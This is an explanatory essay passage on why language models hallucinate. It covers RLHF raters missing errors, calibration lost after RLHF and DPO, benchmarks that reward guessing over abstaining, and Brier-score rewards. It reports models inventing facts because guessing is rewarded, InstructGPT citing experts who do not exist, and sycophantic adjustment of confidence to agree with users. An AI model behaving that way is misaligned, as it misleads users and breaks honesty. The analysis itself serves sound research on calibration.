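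Raters also have to notice a falsehood before they can penalise it. Suppose a rater compares an invented birth date for Marta Vellin with the answer "I don't know". The rater prefers "I don't know" when they discover that the date is wrong, and the date otherwise. If they discover the error 20 percent of the time, the date wins 80 percent of comparisons. The reward model sets its scores to match that share:

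$$\sigma(r_{\text{date}}-r_{\text{abstain}})=0.8\quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{date}}-r_{\text{abstain}}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

Reinforcement learning makes invented dates more common if raters catch fewer than half of the errors. If they caught 70 percent, inventing a date would earn about 0.85 less reward on average than abstaining, so training would favour abstention. Popular misconceptions are easy to look up, so RLHF should reduce them more than it reduces false details about obscure people. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

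Rewarding a model for sounding uncertain also causes problems. OpenAI had instructed the contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that "some experts believe" the act helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that there was no hard scientific evidence for this. The first answer hedged unnecessarily, and the second cited experts who do not exist, despite its hedging.

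*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined human preference datasets used to train chatbots and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. One remedy is to add confidence statements to the comparisons that train the reward model, so that it learns to reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. In experiments on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

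A user's opinion can distort the reward in a similar way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sharma et al. (2024), which connects RLHF with sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user rather than to reflect its chance of being right.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after this further training. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the probability the pretrained model gave each answer closely matched how often that answer was right. After the further training, the match was much worse.

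GPT-4 kept its knowledge after RLHF, as the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried. On TruthfulQA, the base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the score improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of that gain may come from overlap. Still, the results suggest that RLHF can make a model repeat fewer misconceptions while making its probabilities less accurate.

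The mathematics of RLHF helps explain the loss of calibration. Apart from the optional training on pretraining text, InstructGPT's training maximised the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for output *y* to prompt *x*, *π_SFT* is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and *π_RL* is the model in training. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, and *β* sets its size. The model that maximises this average gives each output a probability proportional to

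$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the supervised model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and these match their chances of being correct. Suppose also that the reward for each answer equals that chance. With *β* at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*², or about 7.4. The model then gives A a probability of 0.92, though A is still right only 60 percent of the time. Training therefore makes the model overconfident even though the reward is accurate. GPT-4 could have lost calibration this way, but OpenAI has not published the training details that would confirm it.

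Gao's prediction was about a different kind of calibration. Gao wanted models to ask for information or look it up when they lacked it. A model that can only pick a letter can't do either, so its best policy is to pick the most likely letter every time. Gao did doubt that adjusting *β* would be enough to fix miscalibration, because the penalty applies to a correction in confidence just as it does to any other change. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* proposes a penalty that would be smaller for such corrections than for other changes.

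In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found similar overconfidence when models answer in their own words. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, for example, the confidence is 70 percent. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

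Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of size. Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model was fairly well calibrated and remained so after supervised fine-tuning. Calibration was much worse after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This evidence comes from a single family, and the preferences in its training data came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

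Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the pattern to the loss function. As in the theorem about base models, an overconfident model can lower its maximum-likelihood loss by becoming less confident. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it has the same corrective effect, which DPO and reinforcement learning lack. The explanation also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that difficult, and in mathematics it worsened calibration even in base models. The base models were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a weak plurality of their responses.

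A model that is well calibrated in this sense can still make false statements. The archivist's imitator, for example, has accurate probabilities and still names a town without qualification. But accurate probabilities are useful to a program that withholds answers below a threshold, and RLHF can make these probabilities less accurate. The network may still contain information about whether an answer is correct, since Orgad's probes detected errors fairly well in instruction-tuned models.

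The conversational format may add to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero et al. that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it. This resembles self-delusion, in which a model treats its own output as evidence.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

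Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after later training because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent probability to its best guess at a date. Guessing earns an expected 0.3 points and abstaining earns 0. The researchers prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

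The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten use a language model to check answers, which sometimes accepts a wrong guess as correct.

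Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target *t* to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 50 percent a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the model that is 30 percent sure would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by guessing and should abstain. At 75 percent a wrong answer costs 3 points and guessing averages −1.8.

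The first version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent target, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain by answering whenever it was more than two-thirds sure. At 70 percent confidence, for example, it would average 0.1 points by answering, compared with −0.2 under the correct penalty.

Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers, as have earlier hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. The instructions should state the confidence target, because otherwise developers must choose a level of caution without knowing the penalty, and no single level is best for every penalty. The main benchmarks that developers compete on should also include these targets, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if many other tests reward guessing.

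OpenAI's web page about the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem using results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The last three columns show scores calculated by applying the scoring rules to the published results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Ordinary score | Score at 50% target | Score at 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
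| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on ordinary accuracy, although it made almost three times as many false statements. A model might have abstained more if its instructions had stated the target, so the last two columns show how the rules would rank this behaviour, not how the models would do on a revised test.

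The paper identifies a clear incentive but does not measure how much hallucination it causes. Developers can train for abstention even if it lowers some benchmark scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-thinking-mini. Raters who prefer confident answers could produce the same behaviour without any benchmark. Kang's experiment is better evidence that rewards matter, because the same model guessed when abstaining was penalized as much as an error and abstained when there was no penalty for it.

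Even with a search engine, a model facing ordinary grading gains by guessing when the search fails to find the answer.

### Reasoning models that guessed more

Right-or-wrong grading is now used in training as well as testing. In the newer stage that follows RLHF, a program checks the model's final answer and assigns a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If abstaining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, the reward favours guessing, as the benchmarks do.

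OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports their results on PersonQA, an internal test of facts about public figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was more accurate than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI observed that o3 tends to make more claims, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for o3. The main change would then be that o3 abstained less. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know fewer facts.

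These results fit the argument about rewards. They also count against the idea that practice on a model's own output is enough, since reinforcement learning provides a lot of it. But OpenAI did not isolate the cause, and the models also differ in size and data. The effect is not inevitable, since GPT-5-thinking-mini also reasons before it answers, yet it abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions.

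The 2026 models in Artificial Analysis' test also differ widely in how often they abstain. The scoring favors answering only when a model is more than 50 percent confident, but when the models did not answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstained. This gap is too large to attribute to training on feedback in general. It presumably depends on what each developer rewarded, although the published scores cannot confirm this.

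### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also ask the model to state its confidence and pay it for being accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70 percent chance of rain. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then

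$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

If a model's answer has a 30 percent chance of being right and it states 30 percent confidence, its average reward is 0.09. If it states 90 percent confidence instead, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. Under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the average would be 0.3 in both cases, so the model would have no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

The reward also needs the correctness term, because with the Brier score alone a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the combined reward is highest when the model gives its best answer and states the true chance that the answer is right.

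Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after training with right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was about the same. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration, as Gao expected, if calibration is part of the reward.

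This reward does not teach a model to abstain. Even at 30 percent confidence, an answer earns 0.09, more than the 0 earned by a wrong answer given with zero confidence. The model would still give a birth date for Marta Vellin, with a low confidence score beside it. A developer would then have to withhold answers below a chosen threshold or rely on readers to notice the score.
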